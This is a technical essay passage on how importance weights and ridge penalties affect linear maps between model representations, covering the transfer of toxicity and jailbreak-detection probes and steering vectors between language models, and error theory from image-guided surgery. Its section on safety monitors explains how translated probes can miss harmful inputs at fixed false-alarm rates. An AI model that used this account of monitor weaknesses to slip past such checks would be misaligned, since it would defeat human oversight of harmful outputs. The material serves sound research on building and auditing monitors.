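A ridge penalty restores the influence of the weights because it stops the map from fitting every anchor exactly. Zhai and colleagues repeated their six-image test with a small penalty of 0.1, and the three methods still reached the same coefficients. With a penalty of 10, the methods reached different coefficients, but none still fitted the training images exactly. Similarly, they proved that if a wide penalized network has training error below $\varepsilon$, its output differs from that of an unweighted, unpenalized network by at most an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

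The effect can also be too strong, which matters because ridge maps are common in practice, for example in moving safety monitors between language models. With a penalty of strength $\mu$, the fit minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i \lVert y_i - A x_i \rVert^2 + \mu \lVert A \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lVert A \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared coefficients. Suppose that in the constructed set only the 500 rare anchors vary along some direction, with a mean square of 1, and that this direction is uncorrelated with the others. Without noise, the fit keeps a fraction

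$$\frac{S}{S+\mu}, \qquad S = \sum_i w_i x_i^2 ,$$

of the true coefficient for that direction, where $x_i$ is now the anchor's position along it. Without weights, $S$ is 500, and a penalty of 50 leaves 500/550, or 91%, of the coefficient. Importance weights of 0.02 reduce $S$ to 10, and the same penalty leaves 10/60, or 17%. Without a penalty, the fit keeps the whole coefficient either way.

| Penalty | No weights | Importance weights, direction only rare anchors cover | Importance weights, direction only typical anchors cover |
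|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 99% | 67% | 99% |
| 50 | 91% | 17% | 95% |
| 500 | 50% | 2% | 66% |

When one slope had to fit both groups, accepting a larger error on rare states reduced the error on typical states. Here the typical states do not vary along the direction, so shrinking its coefficient does not reduce their error. With a penalty of 50, the squared error on rare states is 84 times as large with importance weights as without them.

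*High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula that explains the numbers. In a weighted ridge fit, each anchor's effective penalty is the overall penalty divided by the anchor's weight. A penalty of 50 therefore becomes 2,500 for a rare anchor and about 25 for a typical one, and 500/(500 + 2,500) is again 17%. The paper also shows that this extra shrinkage can make the fit less noisy, and that reweighting need not add bias if the penalty is well chosen.

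Without a penalty, only the ratio of the weights matters, but adding one makes their scale matter too. An engineer who leaves typical anchors at a weight of 1 and gives rare ones 0.0101 keeps the same ratio as 1.98 to 0.02 but roughly halves the total weight. If the penalty stays at 50, the fit then keeps only 9% of the coefficient.

The earlier argument that weights are unnecessary when one map is correct for both groups assumed a fit without a penalty. *TRACE* (2026) gives a ridge regression example in which the true coefficients stay the same and only the average input shifts, yet the fitted coefficients change. A gap between weighted and unweighted ridge fits therefore does not prove that the groups need different maps. The comparison is more informative with the penalty close to zero, if there are enough anchors to fit the map with so little regularization.

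Stopping gradient descent early does similar damage, even if the code contains no explicit penalty. The coefficient starts at zero and approaches its true value at a rate proportional to $S$, so importance weights make this approach 50 times slower along the direction that only rare anchors cover. If training stops when the unweighted fit has reached 91% of the true value, the weighted fit has reached about 5%.

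### Shrinking towards a reference map

A ridge penalty pulls the map towards zero, which is rarely a sensible guess. Replacing the penalty with $\mu\lVert A - A_0\rVert^2$ pulls the map towards a reference map $A_0$ instead. An obvious choice for $A_0$ is a map fitted on typical anchors, since these are easy to collect. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (van Wieringen and Binder, 2020) uses this penalty to update a model as new data arrive, with the previous estimate as the reference. This is equivalent to computing the old model's errors on the new data and fitting a ridge correction to them.

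In the simple case above, the new coefficient is a weighted average of the true coefficient and the reference. Suppose the true coefficient for rare states is 1.2 and the reference coefficient is 1. With importance weights and a penalty of 50, the rare anchors get 17% of the weight in this average and the reference gets 83%, so the new coefficient is 1.03, with a squared error of 0.03. Ordinary ridge gives 0.2, with a squared error of 1.

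But the reference has to contain some information about the direction. If typical states do not vary along it, a ridge map fitted on typical anchors has a coefficient of zero for that direction, and the new penalty is no better than the old one. The method helps if typical states vary slightly along the direction and the engineer can fit the reference to a very large number of them with little or no penalty.

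The other drawback is that the map now errs towards treating rare states like typical ones, and the engineer may have collected the rare anchors to correct that mistake. If the true coefficient for rare states is 2, as in the constructed set, the fit gives only 1.17. *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) finds that an incorrect reference can still reduce the error, given a suitable penalty, and that closer references help more. But shrinking towards a reference can be worse than shrinking towards zero if the true coefficient is nearer to zero than to the reference.

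Van Wieringen and Binder simulated a series of small datasets, each with 25 observations and about 100 coefficients to estimate. Ordinary ridge, fitted to each dataset separately, was as inaccurate on later datasets as on earlier ones. When each fit used the previous estimate as its reference, the estimates became less biased and less variable as the series went on. However, all the datasets had the same true coefficients, and typical and rare states may have different ones.

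### Requiring an orthogonal map

An orthogonal map preserves the length of every vector. Its squared coefficients always sum to the number of dimensions, so a ridge penalty adds the same constant to every candidate and doesn't change the choice of map. Whatever the anchor weights are, a state along the direction that only rare anchors cover keeps its full length, although the map may still send it in the wrong direction.

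Requiring the map to be orthogonal reduces accuracy when the two systems differ by more than a rotation. For the satellite and radar encoders of Gokmen and colleagues, a general linear map found the right partner two to five times as often as a rotation did. In the constructed set, where the right slopes are 1 and 2, an orthogonal map can only have a slope of 1 or −1. It would fit typical states perfectly and leave a squared error of 1 on rare ones, whatever the weights.

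An orthogonal map can also be regularized toward a reference. Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022), in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*, rotate brain scans of different people into a common space. Ordinary Procrustes fitting can mix signals from distant parts of the brain, and it often has many equally good solutions. They add a multiple of a reference matrix $F$ to the cross-product matrix $B$ before the singular value decomposition, which is equivalent to adding a penalty $\mu\lVert Q - F\rVert^2$ on the rotation $Q$. Their $F$ has large entries for points that are close together in the brain, so the rotation mainly mixes neighbours. This gave a unique solution and improved classification across people in data from four studies.

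For a translation map, $F$ could be the rotation fitted on typical anchors, which would fill in angles that the rare anchors leave undetermined. This choice also makes the effect of regularization depend on the weights again. Suppose only rare anchors vary within some plane, with a mean square of 1 in each direction, and the correct map rotates this plane by 30° while $F$ does not rotate it. With $\mu = 50$, the fit rotates the plane by 27° without weights and by 5° with importance weights.

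### Choosing the penalty by group

Engineers usually choose a penalty by cross-validation. They fit the map on part of the anchors, test it on the rest, and keep the penalty with the lowest average error. Kimura and Hino describe an importance-weighted version that estimates the average error in use, so rare anchors have only 1% of the influence on the choice.

That can hide a serious loss. For a single direction with true coefficient $\beta$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty with the lowest expected error is $w\sigma^2/\beta^2$, where $w$ is the weight of the anchors that cover it. Suppose two directions have the same $\beta$ and $\sigma^2$, but only typical anchors cover the first and only rare anchors cover the second. With importance weights, the best penalty for the first is 99 times the best penalty for the second.

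Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\sigma^2$ is 1 for three directions. The rare anchors vary along one of them with a mean square of 1, and the typical anchors vary along the other two, with mean squares of 1 and 0.01. The best penalties are about 0.5 for the rare direction and 50 for the typical ones. The table excludes noise that no map could predict.

| Penalty | Typical error | Rare error | Average error in use |
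|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0038 | 0.0019 | 0.0038 |
| 50 | 0.0022 | 0.028 | 0.0025 |

Importance-weighted cross-validation would select the penalty of 50, although it makes the error on rare states about 15 times as large as the smaller penalty does. An engineer who records the errors on rare and typical states separately can see this and weigh them by how much harm they do. Here the smaller penalty is better if an error on a rare state is more than about six times as harmful as one on a typical state. But it makes the map noisier for typical states, mostly along directions in which they vary little, and a real representation may have hundreds of such directions.

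Tuning the penalty on typical anchors alone is no safer, because the best penalty for a new mix of inputs can differ from the best one for the original mix, as Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) prove in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*. The best penalty can even be negative, which enlarges the coefficients instead of shrinking them. It is still positive if only the inputs shift and there are more data points than dimensions, but if the relation between input and output also changes, it can be negative even with plenty of data.

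An engineer who cannot say how harmful errors on rare anchors are can instead limit the error on typical anchors. Van Wieringen and Binder choose the penalty that predicts new data best while letting the error on earlier data grow by a factor of at most $1/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the new data's fraction of the total. If typical anchors are the earlier data and rare anchors the new data, the error on typical anchors could double with 500 of each, but could rise by only 2.5% with 20,000 typical anchors and 500 rare ones.

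Like choosing the weights on held-out anchors, choosing the penalty this way requires far more than ten rare anchors.

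## Safety monitors moved between language models

Companies and auditors monitor language models with probes, which detect toxic text, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and similar problems. A probe multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a fixed coefficient, adds the results, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Probes take very little compute to run, but training one requires labelled examples of harmful text, and a new model normally needs a new probe. A translation map between the models lets an engineer reuse the old probe. In this setting, the rare states are the ones the monitor is meant to detect, so a map that works only on typical states is useless.

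Moving a probe between language models of different origin requires a map between their representations, but closely related models may not need one. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and ran them unchanged on later models built from the same bases. The average direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by less than 0.03. (AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe text above a random safe one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

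### How to carry a probe or a steering direction

Engineers also use directions to steer a model, adding a fixed vector to its state to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more often. A steering vector and a probe are both lists with one number per dimension, but they need different rules when moved between models.

Let $A$ be the source model and $B$ the target. The engineer fits one map in each direction on the same anchors:

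$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b_{A\to B}, \qquad h_A \approx M_{B\to A}\,h_B + b_{B\to A}.$$

In general, neither map is the inverse of the other. If steering moves the source state from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$, the constant cancels and the translated state moves by $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$, which is therefore the steering vector for $B$.

A probe $w_A$ computes the score $w_A^\top h_A$. To get this score from a state of $B$, substitute the reverse map:

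$$w_A^\top h_A \approx \left(M_{B\to A}^\top w_A\right)^\top h_B + w_A^\top b_{B\to A}.$$

The carried probe is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$, which uses the transpose of the reverse map. The last term shifts every score by the same amount, so it affects the threshold but not the AUROC.

For example, suppose each state has two numbers, and $B$ stores the first at ten times its value in $A$ and the second unchanged. If the source probe adds the two numbers, the correct probe for $B$ has coefficients 0.1 and 1. Applying the forward map to the probe would instead give coefficients 10 and 1, and the first number would count a hundred times too much.

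Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much performance is lost by using the wrong rule. They transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment from Llama and Qwen models to Gemma. With the correct rule, the probes kept 86–91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the forward map, they kept at most 17%, and one did worse than chance. Steering vectors transferred from Gemma had 62–81% of the effect of the target model's own vectors with the correct rule, and almost no effect with the probe rule. An orthogonal map avoids the problem because its inverse is its transpose, which makes the two rules identical.

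Chen, Merullo and colleagues used both rules earlier, in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025). They fitted the two maps together and penalized them for failing to undo each other. A probe transferred from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Steering was less reliable, as transferred vectors that change the language of a model's answers worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others.

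With a least-squares or ridge map, carrying a probe to the target model gives exactly the same probe as training a new one by the same regression, with the target's states on the anchors as inputs and the source probe's scores as labels. This holds because fitting a weighted sum of outputs gives the same weighted sum of their separate fits. If the source probe's scores hardly vary across the anchors, the anchors are poor training data.

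### Three studies with different anchors

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and moved them to other Qwen models and to Mistral-7B without using any labels from the target models. As anchors they pooled about 21,000 different texts from the probes' training sets. The AUROC for toxicity was 0.976 on the source model, 0.952 on a 3B Qwen model and 0.926 on Mistral. For jailbreaking (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), it was 0.974, 0.932 and 0.669 on the same three models. Moving the probes to an untrained network with random weights gave AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63, so most of the success depends on what the target model has learned.

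In a separate comparison, Lee and Kondor changed the anchor texts and carried the probes to the smaller Qwen model again.

| Anchor texts | Toxicity | Jailbreaking | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 film reviews | 0.596 | 0.523 | 0.966 |
| ToxicChat (messages to a chatbot) | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.871 |
| All 21,000 texts | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

With film reviews as anchors, the sentiment probe transferred almost perfectly, but the safety probes performed close to chance. Lee and Kondor conclude that the anchors must come from the domain where the monitor will be used, although the anchors don't need labels.

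The other two studies seem to contradict this. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) moved a safety direction from language models to image generators using only harmless anchors. They took 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, averaged the difference between a language model's states on the two prompts in each pair, and translated that average into the space of the text encoder that processes an image generator's prompts. Their 27,000 anchors were Wikipedia passages and captions of ordinary photographs.

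The image generator Flux1-Schnell produced images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe for 30.7% of a set of risky prompts. Steering with a direction computed from unsafe prompts in the generator's own encoder reduced this to 8.5%. Steering with a direction carried over from Llama by a ridge map reduced it to 11.0%, with almost the same image quality. In ten of the twelve combinations of four generators and three source models, the ridge-mapped direction beat the generator's own direction or came within three percentage points of it.

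Sadeghi and Becker also used neutral text. They used 6,400 Wikipedia sentences, each once in full and once cut in half, as 12,800 anchors. They fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B in both directions. The carried probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probes. Carried steering vectors kept 44–93% of the native effect. A probe for questions the model cannot answer kept 89–96%.

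### Why the film reviews failed

The number of anchors does not explain the difference, because ToxicChat's training set has about 5,100 texts, almost the same number as the film reviews. More anchors do help. The average AUROC over Lee and Kondor's five probes rose from 0.73 with 100 anchors to 0.76 with 5,000 and 0.86 with 76,000 (counting repeated texts). But on toxicity, 5,100 messages from ToxicChat did as well as the whole pool of 21,000.

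Perhaps steering vectors are easier to carry than probes, since the film reviews failed with probes and Poppi and colleagues succeeded with steering. Sadeghi and Becker found the opposite. In 11 of 12 combinations of models and concept, the probe kept a larger share of its performance than the steering vector did. (AUROC flatters a probe near its ceiling, but on a scale that corrects for this the probe still came out ahead in nine.)

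Successful steering is also weaker evidence that a map is accurate. Poppi and colleagues rescale each translated vector to a set length, so a map that shrinks the safety direction can still steer well if the vector points the right way. Even a random vector cut the rate of flagged images from 30% to 17% on the generator Z-Image-Turbo and from 38% to 22% on Qwen-Image, though it made the images worse. On Z-Image-Turbo, an orthogonal map cut the rate to 0.2%, compared with 9.1% for the native direction, but it also produced nearly twice as much image distortion by a standard measure, so some of the reduction probably came from damage to the images. The ridge results are more convincing because image quality stayed close to that of native steering.

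Sadeghi and Becker saw something similar in two cases, where sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector, even though they were at right angles to it or pointed slightly away from it.

A better explanation is that Wikipedia covers a broader range of subjects, including wars, crimes, medicine and law, while film reviews mostly cover films. Lee and Kondor's table shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The map fitted on ToxicChat alone transferred sentiment less well than the one fitted on film reviews, and the map fitted on a pool that included both transferred everything.

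The breadth of the anchor texts matters only for its effect on the probe's scores. If moving a probe between models amounts to a regression on those scores, the anchors have to make them vary. Film reviews range from glowing to scathing, so their sentiment scores vary widely. A toxicity probe's scores on the same reviews vary less, and mostly for reasons unrelated to toxicity. The regression is then fitted to these irrelevant differences. Lee and Kondor give a similar explanation, that the anchor texts have to activate the directions the probes measure.

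On this account, the anchors need not contain any harmful text. They only have to vary along the direction the probe uses, and broad neutral text often does. A map can then fit a text poorly overall and still get that direction roughly right. The results of Sadeghi and Becker fit this quite well. Their maps explained 48–70% of the variance of new neutral sentences but only 13–47% of the variance of the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The map from Gemma to Qwen explained only 13% for truthfulness, yet Qwen's probe kept 88% of its above-chance AUROC when applied to Gemma through that map.

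If harmful states need a slightly different matrix from ordinary ones, fitting to harmless anchors alone will not capture the difference, however many anchors there are.

The studies don't settle the disagreement because they differ in too many ways at once. Nobody has transferred the same toxicity probe with a map fitted on film reviews and with one fitted on Wikipedia. ToxicChat differs from the film reviews in topic, format and amount of toxic text, and it was also the source of the toxicity test. About 7.5% of its 5,100 messages are toxic, or roughly 380. Fitting a map on only the 4,700 or so non-toxic messages would show whether the toxic ones matter.

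The explanation suggests a quick check before fitting the map. The engineer can run the source probe on the proposed anchors and compare the spread of its scores with the gap between its scores on known safe and unsafe texts. If the spread is tiny by comparison, a map fitted on those anchors will probably fail to transfer the probe.

### Changing the anchors and changing their weights

These experiments changed which texts serve as anchors, and weights can't make up for anchors that are missing.

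Once some toxic anchors are present, weights and composition act on the same quantity. Suppose toxic texts score $g$ higher on the source probe than harmless ones, on average. With a rare weight share of $\alpha$, the difference between the groups contributes

$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\,g^2$$

to the weighted variance of the scores. This is $0.25g^2$ when toxic texts have half the weight, $0.07g^2$ at ToxicChat's natural 7.5%, and $0.01g^2$ when importance weights reduce them to 1%. For an anchor set without toxic texts, it is zero. So full importance weights make an oversampled set behave more like a set of harmless text, at least along the direction that the monitor reads. As in the earlier examples, the coefficients become noisier, and a ridge penalty shrinks the directions that only the rare anchors reveal.

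Lee and Kondor varied the weights by accident, though none of the three transfer studies set out to do so. Several of their probes shared a dataset, and their pool included it once per probe, which turned 21,000 texts into 76,000 rows. In least squares, a text that appears five times has the same influence as one text with a weight of 5, so removing the duplicates changed the weights but kept every text.

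Removing the extra copies raised the AUROC for toxicity from 0.862 to 0.905 on the smaller Qwen model and from 0.764 to 0.812 on Mistral with one set of 16 probes. With a better-chosen set of 11 probes, the gains were about two points. Most of the extra copies probably came from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful and harmless exchanges that served more than ten of the probes, so removing them would have given ToxicChat a larger share of the weight. The gains show that weights can matter even with 21,000 anchors and a very small penalty. Because the duplicated datasets contained both harmful and harmless texts, the gains do not show what happens when an engineer weights harmful texts up or down. The choice of probes mattered more than removing the copies, since switching from 16 to 11 raised the toxicity AUROC on Mistral from 0.764 to 0.924.

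### A close fit that the receiving model could not use

Judging a map by how closely translated states match the true ones can be misleading, as Zhang and Xin (2026) show in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They fitted a linear map from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million, after scaling the larger model's states to length one. The translated states matched the true ones closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 and 88% of the variance explained. They then gave both models 396 multi-step reasoning questions. While the larger model worked on a question, they replaced its states at one layer with translated states from the smaller one.

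| States at the chosen layer | Answers containing the correct word or phrase |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 8.8% |
| Own states, taken out and put back | 8.8% |
| Own states plus a small translated vector | 9.3% |
| Translated | 0.3% |
| Translated and rescaled to the right length | 0.8% |
| Translated from the wrong question | 0.6% |

Putting the model's own states back changed nothing, so the replacement procedure itself did no harm. The translated states were far too short (about 0.85, against 69 for real ones), but correcting their length hardly helped. The small gain from adding a translated vector was within the noise.

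A translated state with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true one can still have a large error, because the part perpendicular to the true state is about 23% of its length. Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama and Qwen by adding vectors only 10% as long as the state, so an error twice that size can easily matter in some directions. Many states in a language model also share a large common component, which raises the cosine similarity between any two of them but carries little information about what distinguishes one text from another.

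The experiment is small. It covers one pair of models and one layer, and the larger model answered fewer than a tenth of the questions correctly to begin with. Replacing whole states does not always fail. Chen and colleagues did it between two sizes of GPT-2, and the combined model predicted the next word about as well as the smaller model alone. They fitted their map on states at their original length, which may partly explain the better result.

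Moving a monitor also requires less of the translation than Zhang and Xin's work did, because the target model keeps its own states and only the probe's score has to be right. But an error averaged over all dimensions is no better a guide to that score. Suppose a state has 4,096 dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and the probe reads one of them. Harmful texts score 2.5 standard deviations higher than harmless ones, and the translation is perfect except that it lowers the score of harmful texts by 1. That error is about 0.02% of the variance of a state, too small to notice in a measure of fit. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the engineer allows false alarms on 1% of harmless texts, the share of harmful texts the monitor misses rises from 43% to 80%.

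### Measuring what the monitor misses

The engineer can look for such an error directly. For each held-out anchor, the error along the probe's direction is

$$w_A^\top\left(M_{B\to A}\,h_B + b_{B\to A} - h_A\right),$$

the translated score minus the score that the source model would have given. It is best to report its mean and its spread separately for typical and rare anchors. A negative mean on rare anchors pushes harmful texts towards the threshold, and a large spread blurs the two groups together. This check needs no labels beyond knowing which anchors are rare, and it works before anyone has trained a probe on the target model.

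Users of a monitor care about the share of harmful texts it misses at a fixed rate of false alarms. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no one would use. In the weakest of Sadeghi and Becker's cases, a truthfulness probe moved from Llama to Qwen, AUROC fell from 0.96 to about 0.87, keeping 81% of the margin above chance. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, these figures imply the following:

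| False alarms allowed | Missed by Qwen's own probe | Missed by the carried probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 51% |
| 1% | 43% | 76% |

If 100 of 10,000 texts are the kind the monitor should catch, and the engineer allows a false alarm rate of 1%, both probes raise about 99 false alarms. Qwen's own probe catches 57 of the 100 rare texts, and the carried probe catches 24.

Lee and Kondor ran the closest thing to a test of this kind. They had each target model write eight answers to every prompt, then used the transferred probes to pick the safest answer, or to refuse if all eight looked risky. With refusals of harmless prompts held to 10% or less, the share of harmful prompts that got a substantive answer fell from 39.5% to 13.0% on the smaller Qwen model and from 73.8% to 47.8% on Mistral. These results depend on the answers each model generates as well as on the probes, but the Mistral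 result is less encouraging than the probes' AUROC of 0.926 for toxicity on that model.

The source model's threshold may not give the intended false alarm rate on the target model, because the map's constant term shifts the scores and a ridge penalty pulls them towards the average. The engineer can set a new threshold without any harmful text by running the transferred probe on typical inputs and choosing the score that 1% of them exceed.

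The false-alarm rate depends heavily on which harmless inputs count as typical. Tsatsos tested the reused probes on a second set of prompts, where AUROC again stayed about the same or improved, but the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The training set contains prompts of this kind, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Setting a threshold on everyday requests would not reveal these false alarms, so it is worth measuring them separately.

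Estimating the miss rate still takes many held-out rare texts. If the true rate is 20%, the standard error of the estimate is 13 percentage points with ten such texts and about two with 500.

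## Image-guided surgery: a good fit at the anchors and the error at the target

A map can fit its anchors closely and still be wrong at the state that matters. Surgical navigation has a well-developed theory of this problem. A scan taken before a brain operation shows where the tumour is, and the surgeon then has to find the same place in the patient. Small markers on the head show up in the scan, and the surgeon touches each one with a tracked pointer. A computer finds the rotation and shift that best align the markers' positions in the scan with the positions the surgeon touched. The same map then guides an instrument to the tumour, where there is no marker.

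The markers are the anchors of this map. The target is the point the surgeon wants to reach, and it corresponds to a state outside the anchor set.

*Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications* (Fitzpatrick, 2015) gives the history of image-guided surgery. Until the mid-1980s, surgeons had to attach a rigid frame to the patient's head. The first frameless system, in 1986, was designed for an error of 1 mm at the target but achieved 5 mm. A Vanderbilt University system that used markers implanted in bone brought the mean error below 1 mm in a trial with 102 patients in 1994 and 1995. Fitzpatrick, who helped build that system, notes that engineers had known how to fit the map since 1966 but paid very little attention to the error at the target for the next 25 years.

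### Predicting the error at the target

The marker localization error is the distance between a marker's true position and its measured one. The fitting error is the distance that remains between matched markers after applying the map, usually given as a root mean square over all the markers. The target error is the distance between the target's mapped position and its true one. A navigation system can always compute the fitting error, but the surgeon usually cannot measure the target error during an operation.

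Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Predicting error in rigid-body, point-based registration*, derived a formula for the expected squared target error. With $N$ markers and a mean squared localization error of $E_{\text{loc}}$, it is

$$E_{\text{target}} \approx \frac{E_{\text{loc}}}{N} + \frac{E_{\text{loc}}}{3N}\left(r_1^2 + r_2^2 + r_3^2\right).$$

The first term is the error from the shift. The fit moves the centre of one set of markers onto the centre of the other, and averaging $N$ independent errors gives a mean squared error of $E_{\text{loc}}/N$ at that centre.

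The second term accounts for error in the rotation. Every arrangement of markers has three principal axes, which are perpendicular lines through its centre. The ratio $r_k$ is the target's distance from axis $k$ divided by the root-mean-square distance of the markers from that axis. Markers far from an axis fix the rotation about it precisely, but a given error in the angle moves the target more if the target is far from the axis. The denominator contains a 3 because only one of the three perpendicular components of a marker's error, the one along the direction of turning, affects the angle.

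With four markers and a localization error of 1 mm, the expected squared error at the markers' centre is 1/4, because every $r_k$ is zero there, and the typical error is 0.5 mm. At a target three times as far from each axis as the markers are, each $r_k^2$ is 9, so the expected squared error is $1/4 + 27/12 = 2.5$ and the typical error is about 1.6 mm.

The expected fitting error is the same in both cases, because the target does not appear in its formula:

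$$E_{\text{fit}} = \left(1 - \frac{2}{N}\right)E_{\text{loc}} .$$

Four markers supply 12 coordinates. The fit has six free numbers, three for the rotation and three for the shift, so it absorbs half of the squared error and leaves the other half. The typical fitting error is about 0.7 mm regardless of where the target is.

Similar counting applies to a linear translation map, with a worse result. An unweighted least-squares fit with $k$ coefficients per output coordinate and $n$ anchors has an average squared fitting error of $1 - k/n$ times the noise variance. With 1,000 anchors and 768 coefficients, that is only 23% of the noise variance, mainly because the map has so many coefficients. On new states, if they are normally distributed, the map's own squared error is about 3.3 times the noise variance.

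Fitzpatrick quotes a neurosurgeon, Gene Barnett, who reduced the target-error formula to four rules for placing markers: avoid placing them in a line, use more of them, keep them far apart, and centre them on the target. The last rule supports oversampling rare anchors, because doing so moves the centre of the anchor set towards the states the engineer is worried about.

### Why a close fit does not mean a small target error

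*Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* (Fitzpatrick, 2009) shows that a surgeon can't infer a smaller target error than usual from a smaller fitting error than usual. A least-squares fit splits the markers' localization errors into two parts. One part looks like a small rotation or shift, so the fit builds it into the map, which shifts where the map places the target. The rest remains as fitting error. When the localization errors follow a normal distribution, these two parts are independent.

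Fitzpatrick also simulated 100,000 operations with four markers on top of the head, a target near the base of the skull and a localization error of 1 mm. The correlation between fitting error and target error was 0.004.

The proof uses a first-order approximation, which is accurate when the errors are small compared with the distances between markers. It also assumes a given system with a fixed level of localization error. When cases with different levels are pooled, fitting error and target error both rise with the level, so they become correlated. Fitzpatrick suggests that this may be why people believe the two are correlated in general. The average fitting error over many operations shows how noisy a system is. In a single operation, only an unusually large fitting error is informative, because it may mean that a marker has moved or the system is broken.

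Some navigation systems highlight the marker with the largest fitting error, which tempts the surgeon to drop it. When Fitzpatrick simulated dropping that marker, the mean fitting error fell but the mean target error rose. An engineer who discards rare anchor pairs because they fit badly risks the same result, unless there is separate evidence that the pairs are wrong.

Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998) found that the map is generally least accurate near the markers that align best (*Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*). A marker far from the others pulls the map strongly towards its measured position, including any measurement error, so it appears well aligned. Rare anchors can affect a translation map in the same way if their states lie far from the rest. A low fitting error on them is then poor evidence that the map works for rare states.

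West and Fitzpatrick (2000), in *Point-based rigid registration*, concluded from clinical data that the theory behind the target-error formula was useful in practice. Shamir, Joskowicz and colleagues (2009), in *Localization and registration accuracy in image guided neurosurgery*, got less encouraging results. They used landmarks that a neurosurgeon had located on 12 patients, and built 612 test cases by treating one landmark as the target and fitting the map to others. The mean target error was 4.1 mm and the mean prediction was 3.7 mm, so the formula was roughly right on average. Across individual cases, however, the correlation with the target error was only 0.37 for the formula's prediction and 0.19 for the fitting error.

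I would expect a fairly low correlation even from a correct formula.

The formula predicts the average error over repeated operations, and individual errors vary widely around that average. The measured target errors also include the surgeon's error in locating the target landmark, which the formula leaves out. The formula also assumes the same level of localization error for all markers, but on the patient these errors ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 mm.

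### Unequal noise and arbitrary weights

The assumption of equal noise is even less accurate for optical trackers, because their errors can be two or three times as large in one direction as in the others. Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick (2010), in *General Approach to First-Order Error Prediction in Rigid Point Registration*, therefore let the amount and direction of noise differ between markers. They also allow any weights, including ones unrelated to noise.

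Their calculation starts with how far each marker would move if the map turned or shifted slightly, a motion described by six numbers. Near the right answer, a weighted least-squares fit is a linear rule that turns the markers' errors into errors in those six numbers. Applying the rule to the covariance of the markers' errors gives the covariance of the six numbers, much as in the formulas for a spacecraft's rotation. The last step converts the errors in the six numbers into a displacement at the chosen target, which gives an error for each point in the patient's head. One experimental display, in *Visual display for surgical targeting*, draws this error as an ellipse around the instrument's tip and another around the target, each meant to contain the true position 95% of the time.

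Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick also prove, to first order, that fitting error and target error are independent when the weights match the noise. In simulations with equal weights, they found a negligible correlation between the two. Importance weights are usually neither matched to the noise nor equal, so these results do not carry over directly. Where typical anchors also determine the map, a rare anchor with a weight of 0.02 has little influence, and its fitting error is almost as informative as a held-out anchor's error. Where only rare anchors cover a direction, they determine an unpenalized fit in that direction however small their weights are, and the fitting error is again misleading.

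### The uncertainty of a translated state

The same calculation works for a linear translation map. Take one output coordinate at a time. Let $X$ be a matrix with the source state of one anchor in each row, $y$ the list of the anchors' true values for that coordinate, and $W$ a diagonal matrix of the anchors' weights. With a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$, the fitted coefficients are

$$\hat\beta = A^{-1}X^\top W y, \qquad A = X^\top W X + \lambda I .$$

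Here $A$ is only shorthand, and $\hat\beta$ is one row of the map. *Implicit Regularization Paths of Weighted Neural Representations* (2024) uses the same estimator for neural network features, but scales the weights and the penalty differently.

Suppose that one linear map is right for all states, so that $y = X\beta + e$, where the noise $e$ is independent between anchors and has variance $\sigma^2$. Because $X^\top W X = A - \lambda I$, substituting for $y$ gives

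$$\hat\beta - \beta = -\lambda A^{-1}\beta + A^{-1}X^\top W e .$$

The first term is the bias from the penalty, and only the second is random. For a new state $x$, the prediction is $x^\top\hat\beta$, and its variance is

$$\sigma^2\, x^\top A^{-1} X^\top W^2 X A^{-1} x .$$

The weights appear squared in the middle because each one multiplies its anchor's noise. If every weight is 1, the expression simplifies to $\sigma^2 x^\top(A^{-1} - \lambda A^{-2})x$, which *$\lambda$-Regularized A-Optimal Design and its Approximation by $\lambda$-Regularized Proportional Volume Sampling* (2020) derives for ordinary ridge regression. As in surgery, the variance depends on where $x$ lies relative to the anchors, not on the fitting error.

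To see what importance weights do, suppose that each state has two numbers and that there are 500 typical and 500 rare anchors. The first number has a mean square of 1 in both groups. The second has a mean square of 1 for rare anchors but 0.01 for typical ones. The two numbers are uncorrelated within each group. The fit has no penalty, and the weights are, as before, 1.98 for typical anchors and 0.02 for rare ones.

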